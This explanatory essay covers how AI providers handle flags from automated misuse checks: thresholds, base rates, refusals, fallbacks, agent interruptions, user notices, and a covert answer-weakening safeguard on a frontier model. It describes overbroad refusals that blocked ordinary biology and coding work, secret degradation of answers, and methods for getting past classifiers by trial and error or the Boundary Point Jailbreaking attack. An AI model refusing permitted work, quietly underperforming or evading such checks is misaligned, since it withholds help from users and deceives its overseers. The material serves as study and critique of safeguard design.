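# What AI systems and operators should do after a misuse check fires

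## What is a misuse flag, and what decisions follow it?

Companies that sell access to AI models forbid some uses, such as fraud, threats of violence, weapons development and the sexual exploitation of children. Nobody could read every request, so the companies run automated tests, called misuse checks, that look for signs that a request, a reply or an account breaks the rules. A check that finds enough signs raises a flag. The flag is only a suspicion, so someone still has to decide what to do with the request, what to tell the person who sent it, and whether to escalate the matter, possibly to the police.

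Many misuse checks are classifiers, programs that sort text or images into categories. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, builds its classifiers out of Claude and runs several at once, each watching for one kind of harm, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also uses blocklists and hash-matching (*Transparency & content moderation*). Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, so a match comes close to proof of what the file is. A classifier gives only a score, so people have to choose a threshold, the score at which it becomes a flag.

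Lowering a check's threshold catches more misuse but raises more false alarms. In policing, vendors and agencies often set thresholds out of public view, according to Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026). By contrast, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers set the threshold for a check on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set it so that the check would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They based that rate on how many ordinary conversations they were willing to interrupt, not on how suspicious a request must look to count as misuse. Thresholds can also vary by user, and in *Our Approach to User Safety*, Anthropic reserves the right to make its checks temporarily more sensitive for users who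 repeatedly break its rules.

Each flag involves up to three parties. The provider runs the model. An operator is a business that builds its own product on the provider's model through an API (an interface between programs). The end user is the person typing. ChatGPT and Claude's own app have no operator, so the provider deals with the end user directly. The model's training also matters, because it may lead the model to refuse a request that no check flagged or answer one that a check did flag.

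When people use a model through an operator's product, the provider may be unable to tell them apart. Anthropic advises operators to store an ID with each call to the model and to consider assigning one to each user, so that they can find the person behind a violation. This matters to operators because Anthropic bases its warnings on the level of violations across an operator's entire API account. A few users could therefore trigger a warning for a business even if thousands of others follow the rules.

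### One request, followed through

In a hypothetical case, a company sells small businesses an assistant that writes letters and emails, built on a provider's model. One user asks for an email that looks as if it came from a large bank, tells the reader their account is locked, and asks them to sign in through a link. The provider's fraud check scores the request at 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the threshold of 0.90. Thieves write such emails, but so do security trainers whom companies hire to send fake ones to their staff and see who clicks.

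Software has to handle the request while the user waits. The provider can let the model answer and just record the flag, refuse the request, or pass it to a less capable model, called a fallback. Anthropic can also add instructions that steer Claude's reply and, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. If Anthropic stops it, the user sees a notice that may or may not explain why, for example that the request looked like an attempt to impersonate a bank. The provider also logs the text, the score, the time, the action it took, and the code the operator uses to identify the user.

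The next day a human reviewer opens that record. The request alone doesn't show whether the user is the thief or the trainer, but earlier in the conversation the user may have asked for a staff quiz on spotting fraud or uploaded 4,000 private addresses. This is why OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time, according to the company's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They can dismiss a flag, send it on for closer review, or find a violation.

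If the reviewer finds fraud, an account action may follow: a warning, a restriction, a suspension or a ban. In the invented case, it is not obvious whose account the action should apply to, since the provider has a contract with the operator and knows the end user only as a code. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically responds to problematic content in its own consumer products with a warning or a blocked reply, and bans users only for egregious behaviour. Banned users can appeal, and some appeals succeed. For January to June 2026, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, though Anthropic also bans people for reasons that have little to do with misuse, such as opening an account from an unsupported country.

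The last decision is whether the provider should tell anyone outside the company. It might warn the bank or other AI companies, or make a referral, which is a report to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and a fake bank email would not normally meet that test.

In practice, the action on the request, the notice and the account action sometimes happen together instead of in this order. For example, Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reported that when a ChatGPT user asks for material that sexualises children, a warning screen now appears and the account is suspended for 24 hours (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).

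A response can aim to stop the harm, deter the person from trying again, correct errors, or learn something that improves later decisions. These aims conflict in the bank email case, where the provider has to choose a response before it knows whether the user is a thief or a trainer. Stopping the harm means refusing at once, but a thief can learn from a refusal that he needs to change the wording. If the provider watched him for a day instead, it might learn which other accounts he uses and where his links lead, but some of his emails would reach their victims in the meantime. A ban might deter him, or he might open a new account under another name, and the provider would have to find him again. A trainer needs to know exactly what set off the check before she can contest it, but the same explanation would show a thief how to avoid it.

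### Why most flags for rare harms are wrong

The likelihood that a flagged person is misusing the service depends on the accuracy of the check and, even more, on the base rate, which is the share of all users who are misusing the service. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000,000 users plan serious harm. A check catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. Human reviewers then look at every flag and uphold 90% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones.

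| Invented example | Planning serious harm | Not planning harm | Share planning harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the check | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After human review | about 8 | about 20 | about 29% |

Each of the thousand is a false positive, a flag on activity that breaks no rule. If b is the base rate, c is the share of misusers that the check catches and f is the share of innocent users that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is bc / (bc + (1 − b)f). When b is tiny, most flags are wrong unless f is tiny too. For even half the flags in this example to be right, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent user in 110,000, which is more than a hundredfold improvement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this problem to testing for a disease that affects one person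 in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Card fraud is far more common, so the same error rate gives a very different result. *How we built it*, an engineering article from around 2023 by the payment processor Stripe, put fraud at about one payment in 1,000 and reported that Stripe's system wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments. If the system caught 90% of the fraud (a figure borrowed from the invented example), a million payments would produce 900 correct blocks and about 1,000 wrong ones. Nearly half the blocks would be correct, compared with fewer than one flag in a hundred for the rare plotters.

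Better checks make flags more reliable. According to Technopolis News, OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse images flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while catching the same number of abusive ones, so each flag was about twice as likely to be right. The same improvement would raise the share of correct flags in the invented example from 0.9% to about 1.7%.

Human review helps much more in the table, but only because the example assumes that reviewers judge independently. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI tools that test computer systems for weaknesses, calculates the general effect of two checks in a row. Where 5% of cases are real, adding a judge after a crude scorer raises the share of positives that are correct from 14% to 57%, provided that the two err independently. The gain shrinks as the judge repeats more of the scorer's mistakes, and disappears if it repeats them all.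 A human reviewer who sees only the score and the flagged sentence will probably repeat nearly all of them. A second check is worth having when the reviewer has new evidence, such as the rest of the conversation.

### What a flag can justify

The same flag can therefore justify one action but not another. If the provider in the example only withholds one reply, about 1,000 innocent people and nine dangerous ones lose an answer, which many would accept. If it closes every flagged account, it shuts out more than a hundred innocent users for each plotter. Sending all the flags to the police would be worse still. After review, 28 people are left, about eight of them dangerous, and the choice is hard because reporting them might send the police to 20 innocent people, while the other eight might be planning a massacre. Arithmetic alone can't settle how to weigh those harms, but it does show that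 the review has to come first. The review also invades people's privacy, since strangers read about a thousand private conversations to find eight dangerous people. Two of the ten plotters are still missed, one by the check and one by the reviewers.

Anthropic's weapons check works this way. A test that uses little compute screens all traffic, and frequent false flags are acceptable because a flag leads to a more powerful classifier instead of a refusal. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic went to the second classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the finished system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

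That rate is per query, but account actions apply to people. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day would get a false flag about every 100 days if the errors were spread evenly, which they surely aren't. A check for chemical weapons will wrongly flag a chemistry teacher more often than the average user, and a rule that banned users after a fixed number of flags would catch her long before it caught a careful criminal who seldom writes.

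### Payment teams, platforms and AI labs

Payment fraud teams and online platforms have been making these decisions for much longer than AI labs have. Their experience only partly applies to AI, because the three groups differ in what they can see and what they find out afterwards.

A payment team often finds out whether it judged a payment correctly. When cardholders notice a charge they don't recognise, they dispute it, and the bank takes the money back from the business. This reversal, called a chargeback, may come weeks after the sale and costs the business $128 on average, according to Stripe's *Chargeback prevention tools*. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* advises businesses to feed chargebacks back into the model that scores new payments. But chargebacks are a noisy signal of fraud, because some follow from a mistake by the business and some from "friendly fraud", in which customers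 dispute purchases they really made. A payment that the system blocked also can't lead to a chargeback, so a team learns much more about the fraud it let through than about the honest customers it turned away.

Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube seldom get such a definite answer. But apart from private messages, much of what they judge is public, so the moderator, the author, an outside researcher and a court can all look at the same post and argue about it. Other users can also report it.

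AI labs mostly have neither advantage. Their users' conversations are private, and outsiders can report a ChatGPT conversation to OpenAI only if somebody has shared it. Labs also usually can't see what a user does next, because it happens elsewhere. There are exceptions. When OpenAI banned a group of accounts behind a Russian influence campaign in August 2026, it could follow the material onto the open web and judge that the campaign had reached fairly small audiences, as it reported in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

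O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the more usual position in a letter to the Canadian government. In June 2025 an automated check flagged a ChatGPT account, staff reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it. The reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning, so the company did not tell the police. Eight months later, according to police allegations reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI discovered only after the person's name became public that they had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed. This one case cannot show how often banned users go on to hurt anyone, and bans after which nothing happens don't make the news. The published figures don't show it either. OpenAI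 counted more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) pointed out, did not break them down by outcome.

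## What should happen to the flagged request itself?

The provider usually has to respond before a reviewer has seen the request, and most flags for rare harms are wrong, so the response has to be acceptable for an innocent user. A second check or an answer from a weaker model inconveniences that user much less than a refusal, which leaves them with no answer, and either may still keep an attacker from getting the help he wanted. Refusal is better when the flag is almost conclusive, as with a match to a known abuse image, or when even a mediocre answer would do harm.

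### Refusals, partial answers and delays

A check can trigger a refusal before the model writes anything or partway through its reply, when some of the text may already be on the user's screen. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* guide tells developers to discard this partial text, but they can't take back what a user has already copied. In the bank email case, a refusal means the security trainer must write her test email herself. The thief can reword his request or try another company's model, so he may lose only a few minutes. Refusals hinder an attacker most when he can't find equally good help elsewhere.

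Operators can also mishandle a refusal. Anthropic's API returns it as a successful response with a field giving the reason the model stopped, so a product that checks only for errors may show its user a blank reply. This matters more as refusals become more common. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Amazon Web Services' guide to one of Anthropic's most capable models, warns that the model's refusal rates are "materially higher" than those of earlier Claude models.

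A partial answer leaves out the dangerous detail and gives the rest. A classifier can only stop text or let it through, so the model has to write the partial answer. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes training ChatGPT to do this and calls it safe completion. A model asked for the fake bank email might instead explain how staff can recognise such emails. The trainer would get part of what she needs and the thief would get very little, though he could try to collect the missing pieces by asking innocent-looking questions in separate chats.

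OpenAI has a countermeasure for that tactic, but so far only for suicide, self-harm and violence against others. A model writes short notes about worrying things a user said earlier, and ChatGPT can use the notes in later chats for a limited time. In simulated high-risk cases spanning several conversations, the rate of safe replies rose by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell how often the model still fails to reply safely.

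ChatGPT leaves some details out of its answers for all users. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would no longer reconstruct past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". A refusal under this rule doesn't imply suspicion of the user, because the rule doesn't depend on a judgement about them. But the rule also keeps the details from historians, and an attacker may still find them elsewhere online.

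The provider can also delay the reply while it runs a further check. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how this works for developers who use its API. A reply normally appears on the screen as the model writes it, but if a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold the reply back until the further check has finished. If the request passes, the text starts to appear after a short delay, and if it fails, the user sees none of it. As with Anthropic's two-stage weapons check, the delay is only worthwhile if the further check is better than the first.

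Delays can spread beyond the suspicious request. In a help page on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says that if an account sends many risky-looking requests about biology or cybersecurity, everything it sends may get extra checks for a while. A security researcher might then have to wait longer even for a recipe. New activity of the same kind extends the period. OpenAI tells users that seeing a notice about the checks doesn't by itself mean they broke a rule. It may also let them choose to retry the request on a faster, less capable model that doesn't need the extra check.

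### Sending the request to a weaker model

When a check flags certain requests in Anthropic's own apps, the system automatically reruns the request on a less capable Claude model in the same conversation. The conversation then stays with that model until the user switches back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and she can edit her message or send it to the weaker model herself. After an automatic switch, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic had earlier put some hidden safeguards on Claude Fable 5 but withdrew them in June 2026, as Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

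A fallback to a weaker model assumes that the weaker model can't help an attacker enough to be dangerous. An innocent user still gets an answer, though a worse one. This only works when the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. Almost any model can write a convincing fake email from a bank, so a fallback would help a scammer nearly as much as the original model would. Fallbacks therefore suit advanced biology and hacking much better than fraud.

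Anthropic's rules for Claude Opus 5.5 differ by subject:

| Flagged request to Opus 5.5 | What happens | Does Anthropic bill a refusal that comes before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 answers | No |
| Biology that could help or harm, such as virology | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Some work on building the most advanced language models | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
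| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Anthropic blocks it outright | Yes |

The check in the last row targets distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the output of a better one. Falling back to a weaker model would presumably help little, since that model's reasoning may be worth copying too. Innocent developers can trip this check without knowing it, because many tell a model to write out its thinking in a scratchpad before it answers. Anthropic's recommended fix is to ask for a short explanation instead, not to retry the same prompt on another model.

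Anthropic charges for some refusals to make coordinated attacks more expensive. An attacker may send thousands of versions of the same request to find one that the check misses, which would be cheap if refusals were free. The charge depends on the length of the request, so someone who asks one short question would pay very little, while a developer who attaches long files would pay more. Anthropic charges only in the categories where it measures the fewest false positives, and it said in September 2026 that the list of categories may change.

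A check can have few false positives and still flag many innocent people, because Anthropic counts a flag as false only when the request falls outside the topics the check is meant to cover. A vaccine researcher who asks about virology breaks no rule, but the check covers her topic, so Anthropic counts the flag as correct. If she uses the API with a fallback to a weaker model, she pays for both the refusal and the weaker model's answer.

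On the API, operators have to set up the fallback themselves. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, Anthropic sends later messages straight to the weaker model, including harmless ones. This saves the operator from paying for repeated, predictable refusals and makes it harder for an attacker to get the stronger model to comply through follow-up questions. If the weaker model is overloaded, the user gets the refusal, so an operator needs enough spare capacity on both models.

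### The biology block on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a check so broad that it blocked almost all questions about biology. The next day, The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). Anthropic had expected complaints. It explained its reasons in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) when it narrowed the check in August.

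Its argument starts with the model's abilities. Fable 5 beats experts at some complex biological tasks, and Anthropic's tests suggested that it could give someone building a biological weapon help they couldn't find anywhere else. Harmful and useful requests in biology also look alike, so a skilled attacker can present his work as legitimate research. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the germ they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Training a check to tell the difference and withstand attempts to trick it takes time.

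Anthropic therefore considered whether to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the check, or to release the model with a crude check and refine it afterwards. With the crude check, a student whose harmless question set it off would get her answer from a weaker model, while programmers and everyone else could use the new one. Anthropic judged that many such small losses were better than a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

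The comparison is partly persuasive. Apart from the wasted effort, a biologist who received a weaker model's answer was hardly worse off than if Anthropic had released nothing. Other users gained about six weeks with the model before the update, not counting a gap in June when Anthropic withdrew it because of US export controls. But the argument justifies a broad check only while a better one is out of reach. A company that is already selling the model has less reason to hurry to develop one, and the people who lose out are too few to put much pressure on it.

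Anthropic narrowed the check by rewriting the rules that define what it should catch. It described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then used the rules to produce new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 can now usually help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study for a biology course. It still hands questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Anthropic doesn't consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development.

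If the new check catches dangerous requests as well as the old one did, about 85% of the original fallbacks in those tests were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. But Anthropic reported only that the new check still "generally" fires on harmful and professional research requests, without saying how many it misses. The 85% therefore measures what innocent users gained, but it doesn't show whether attackers gained too.

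The check also disrupted research that had nothing to do with germs. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA data. In *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026), he recounts asking Fable 5, on the day of its release, to plan a translation of salmon's code into another programming language. The system immediately flagged his detailed instructions and offered to send them to Opus 4.8, although only the software's purpose was biological. His loss was limited because earlier Opus models had already handled several similar translations for him. A researcher who needed something that only Fable 5 could do would have lost much more.

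### Pausing or ending the conversation

A pause stops a conversation until the user does something, such as editing her message. Ending the conversation goes further, because she has to start again without the earlier context. In the October 30 announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. After several such endings, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The company's system imposes these endings, unlike cases where the model itself ends the chat.

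The feature has probably launched. OpenAI said in October that the new safeguards would start rolling out within weeks. By November, its help page on account warnings linked to a guide for people whose chats ChatGPT had ended over concerns about violence, but the page didn't give a start date. Bot Mutiny noted that the announcement didn't define the warning signs or give the number of chats OpenAI expected to end.

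Ending a chat does little on its own to stop a determined person, who can open a new one. But it cuts off a long exchange in which the model may have been drawn deeper into someone's plans, and the threat of an account pause makes it more effective. The harm to innocent users varies widely. A crime novelist is annoyed to lose her working notes, while someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may lose the only conversation they were willing to have about them.

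ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reported a gentler option for people in distress: OpenAI routes sensitive chats to safer versions of its models. This resembles Anthropic's fallback, except that OpenAI picks the second model because it handles such conversations better. Rerouting is a better first response to an uncertain flag than ending the chat because the user can keep talking. Ending the chat is easier to justify when the person keeps returning to a plan to hurt someone and the model's replies aren't calming them down.

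### When an agent is halfway through a task

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, searching the web and sending messages. Anthropic's checks examine everything the model reads during the task, including search results, uploaded files and its stored memory of earlier chats. Text that the user has never seen can therefore set off a flag.

A flag on something an agent read is much weaker evidence against the user than a flag on something the user typed. Suppose the letter-writing assistant from the bank email case also sorts its user's inbox, and the fraud check fires when it opens a thief's email imitating her bank. The check correctly flagged the email, but the user is the target of the fraud. A check could also fire when an agent reads a news story about a bombing, a security team's report on a virus, or a web page where an attacker has planted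 instructions for agents to follow. The provider should therefore record whether the user typed the flagged text or the agent read it before anyone considers a warning or a ban.

In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, an unverified post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports losing their ChatGPT account and suspects the cause was a bot they had built to filter other people's chats. If the user is right, the check mistook material they were moderating for their own behaviour.

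Stopping an agent can also cause damage. If a flag stops the assistant after it has sent 40 of 200 invoices, the other 160 customers don't get theirs. If the operator's software then restarts the task automatically, the first 40 may get two. OpenAI has faced the same problem with a system that checks whether its Astra models, its most capable public ones, have misunderstood their instructions, rather than whether users are misusing them. Most of the advice in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* applies to both kinds of check.

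The operator should first stop further actions in that conversation and not retry them automatically. It should keep the records of what the agent did, and the person responsible for the task should compare them with what she wanted. OpenAI's monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't reverse it. Even an alert that an action was blocked doesn't prove that the agent has stopped, so the operator has to check its own systems.

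Undoing the work automatically would usually be a mistake, because the flag is likely to be wrong and the reversal could destroy good work. A person can restore a deleted file from a backup after confirming that the deletion was an error, but nobody can recall an email that has reached a stranger, so some actions need human approval before they happen. OpenAI recommends such approval for consequential actions, and its monitor concentrates on access to sensitive data, transfers of it, and destructive changes. Requiring approval for every step would defeat the purpose of an agent, and people who approve hundreds of harmless steps stop reading them.

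Users' options after a stop depend on the product. In ChatGPT, they can often read what the monitor found and let the task continue, with the monitor still running. On the API, the conversation can't resume, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*. In some cases, such as on mobile or for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't store, users get no detailed explanation. Before the Astra release, Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some harmless work and conceded that they would cause more friction than it wanted.

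Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that a weaker fallback model can sometimes continue from where the first model stopped, without repeating completed steps that ran on Anthropic's servers, such as web searches. Anthropic tells developers to drop from the conversation, before the next turn, any requests the first model had made to the operator's own software. This is sensible because an agent might otherwise act on a half-finished plan, but the operator still has to find out which of those requests its software had already carried out.

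### What payment teams do between approving and blocking

When a card payment looks suspicious, payment teams have an option between approving and blocking it that AI providers mostly lack. The cardholder's bank can ask the customer to confirm the payment, often with a code sent to their phone or a tap in the bank's app. A thief who has only the card number will usually fail this check, and it takes an honest customer perhaps half a minute. Some honest customers give up, though, because their phone is in another room or the code never arrives.

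In the earlier example based on Stripe's error rate, a system checked a million payments and blocked 900 fraudulent ones and 1,000 honest ones. Suppose the business asked for a code in all 1,900 cases instead, and that 95% of the thieves failed while 10% of the honest customers gave up (both figures are invented). It would stop 855 frauds instead of 900, and lose 100 honest sales instead of 1,000. At Stripe's average of $128 per chargeback, the 45 additional frauds would cost $5,760, so the business would come out ahead if each of the 900 sales it kept earned more than about $6.40.

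On the same assumptions, asking everyone to take the extra step would make nearly 100,000 honest customers give up, and would catch only the last 100 thieves. The extra step works because fraud is common in the small group that the first check flags. Real cases are uncommon among requests flagged for rare harms such as weapons plots, so even a small extra step would mostly burden innocent people.

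A code also settles a simpler question than the one an AI provider faces. With a stolen card, the bank mostly needs to know whether the customer is the cardholder. The bank learns much less from a code when a fraudster has talked the real cardholder into paying. An AI provider usually faces the second kind of case, since the thief who wants a fake bank email can prove who he is. Proof of identity might deter him, because it would be harder to return under another name after a ban, but it wouldn't show what he wanted the email for. The closest equivalents to the code are programmes in which security professionals and biologists prove their credentials and purpose in advance. These programmes spare them some blocks but don't help a stranger whose first request is flagged.

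## What should the user be told?

When a check stops a stranger's request, the notice on her screen may be her only information about the decision. The company can use it to tell her that a safeguard acted, which rule applies, what evidence set off the check, and what she can do next. In the bank email case, both the security trainer and the thief would want to know all of this. Companies often leave something out to avoid helping people like the thief.

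Nearly every notice should tell the user that a safeguard acted and what she can do about it, and most should name the rule. The case for withholding information is strongest for the evidence, but it applies only to some kinds of evidence.

### What each part of a notice does

A user who doesn't know that a safeguard acted may blame her own wording, or rely on an answer that the provider deliberately weakened. The provider can rarely hide from an attacker that a safeguard acted anyway, because a thief who asks for an email and doesn't get one can see that something stopped him. The provider can choose whether the user finds out only when the safeguard has no visible effect, for example when it weakens the answer or records the flag.

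Telling users which rule a warning concerns helps them fix the problem. An account warning from OpenAI may concern harassment, phishing or misused API keys, and a developer whose key was stolen has to respond differently from a harasser. Some warnings also set a deadline, after which OpenAI may close the account, and a user who isn't told what the problem is may not know what to fix in time. Naming the rule also helps an attacker narrow down which check he has to get past, but a phisher posing as a bank can usually guess the rule anyway.

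Naming the suspected violation can harm a user who was wrongly flagged. If a notice about child abuse appears on a shared family computer, a relative may read it before the user does. OpenAI's warnings refer to activity that "may conflict" with its policies, which is the right way to describe a suspicion.

Users often need to know more than which rule they allegedly broke to contest a decision. The forum user with the moderation bot knew from the suspension email that it concerned the policy on child sexual exploitation, but had to guess which activity had triggered the check. The user also writes in *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)* that the email mentioned an earlier warning, which they could not find in their inbox.

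A notice can identify the message or file that set off the check, quote the phrase that triggered it, or give the score and the threshold. An attacker learns almost nothing from being told which message it was, because he knows what he sent. But that information can be decisive for a user whose account has been taken over, or whose agent opened a file she never read. Phrases and scores are more useful to an attacker.

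Advice on what to do next carries the least risk. The trainer might edit her request, switch to another model, apply for verified access or appeal. On an API, though, the reason for a refusal goes to the operator's software, so the operator has to explain it in a way the end user can act on.

Operators complain about notices too. In *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer objects to bans without warning, for unclear reasons, over requests that had passed OpenAI's own moderation tool. The post includes no supporting documents. But an operator can't stop the user responsible unless the provider identifies the requests, for example by the code the operator attached to them.

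### What an attacker learns from a refusal

Suppose the thief's request contains 20 suspicious phrases, three of which would each set off the fraud check. If the notice quotes those three, he can remove them in one go. Otherwise, he can delete all 20, see that the request passes, and put the phrases back one at a time, dropping any that bring back the refusal. That takes 21 attempts instead of one, which is tedious by hand, but a script could do it in minutes. Withholding the phrases would therefore barely slow an organised offender, though it would put off an impatient one.

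Real classifiers judge a text as a whole instead of looking for phrases, but trial and error works on them too. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, built an automated attack that got past Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and the input check on OpenAI's GPT-5. The only feedback the attack needed was whether the check had flagged each attempt, with no scores or reasons. But it set off many flags, so the researchers recommended that providers look for patterns across requests.

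An attacker like this learns enough from the refusal itself, and the provider can't hide refusals without deceiving everybody. A limit on repeated flagged attempts would hinder him more than a vague notice would, and it would burden the trainer much less. Some details would still help him. A score, for example, would show him after every attempt whether he was getting closer, so he would need fewer attempts and might set off too few flags for anyone to notice.

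A good notice might therefore tell the trainer that her request looks like an attempt to impersonate a bank, and that she can edit it or apply for access as a security tester. The notice can leave out the score and the threshold, which only the reviewer handling an appeal needs to see.

### The hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it tried using a safeguard without telling users when it was active. The safeguard would make the model less effective for some work on building the most advanced language models. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of the model's system card, a 319-page document on its abilities and safety tests, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

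The safeguard's targets included the systems that prepare and supply training data, the computer networks that train models, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the safeguard to a worry that Claude might help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own, perhaps without similar precautions. Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but some people would ignore them.

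News reports disagreed about what the safeguard did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that flagged requests went to a less capable model. The card's original text, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, rules this out. It said that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model but would itself answer less well. Anthropic listed three possible ways to weaken the answers: changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity while it ran (steering vectors), and adjusting the model with a small amount of extra training (parameter-efficient fine-tuning).

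The original card also gives the best available figure for how many people this affected. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Because this was a forecast and counted correct and mistaken flags together, we can't use it to work out how many innocent users got worse answers. The revised description of the safeguard no longer includes the figure.

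Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, who was appalled to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that AI labs exaggerate dangers to protect a monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would increase its lead by using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Telling users about the restriction would not resolve that complaint. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared that researchers using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help too.

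In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the original policy a serious mistake but defended Anthropic's right to keep others from using its models to develop frontier AI, even if part of the motive was commercial.

When Anthropic withdrew the policy, it explained why it had kept the safeguard hidden, in a post quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which Anthropic said allowed it to release the model quickly with "very few false positives".

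This reasoning is coherent but suits this case badly. If attackers can't see where the boundary lies, they can't search along it for gaps, so the provider can leave a smaller margin around forbidden requests and give more innocent users the full model. However, a company that trains frontier models tests what it builds, and can run Claude's code, time it and compare the result with another model's. A graduate student is much less likely to notice that an answer was deliberately poor, so the safeguard was probably hidden most effectively from people it wasn't meant for.

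Secrecy also kept users from reporting mistakes. A student who sees a refusal can complain or go elsewhere, but one who unknowingly gets weakened advice may spend weeks building on it. Anthropic gave no figure for its false positives, and no outsider could have worked one out. Weakening a model as it runs can also have unintended effects. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, according to the revised card.

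The card disclosed the practice but not the individual cases, so anyone who worked on AI had reason to distrust every disappointing answer. Leaving the practice out of the card would have been worse, because critics learned about it from the disclosure.

Anthropic reversed the policy the next day, admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and hacking requests already did, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. By Anthropic's own reasoning, visibility was likely to have this effect, and it was still worthwhile, because a user who is wrongly refused at least knows to look for help elsewhere. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

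### Do explanations and warnings change what people do?

So far, the argument for notices has been that innocent users need them. Notices might also reduce misuse, and the best evidence on this comes from social media.

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, a site of discussion groups whose moderators may or may not explain why they removed a post. Users who got explanations had lower odds of having another post removed later. The researchers' model suggested that explaining every removal would cut those odds by about a fifth. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people, which is encouraging for companies that can't write millions of notices by hand. But the study didn't assign explanations at random. Moderators may have been more likely to give them to users who looked willing to learn,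 and those users might have improved anyway.

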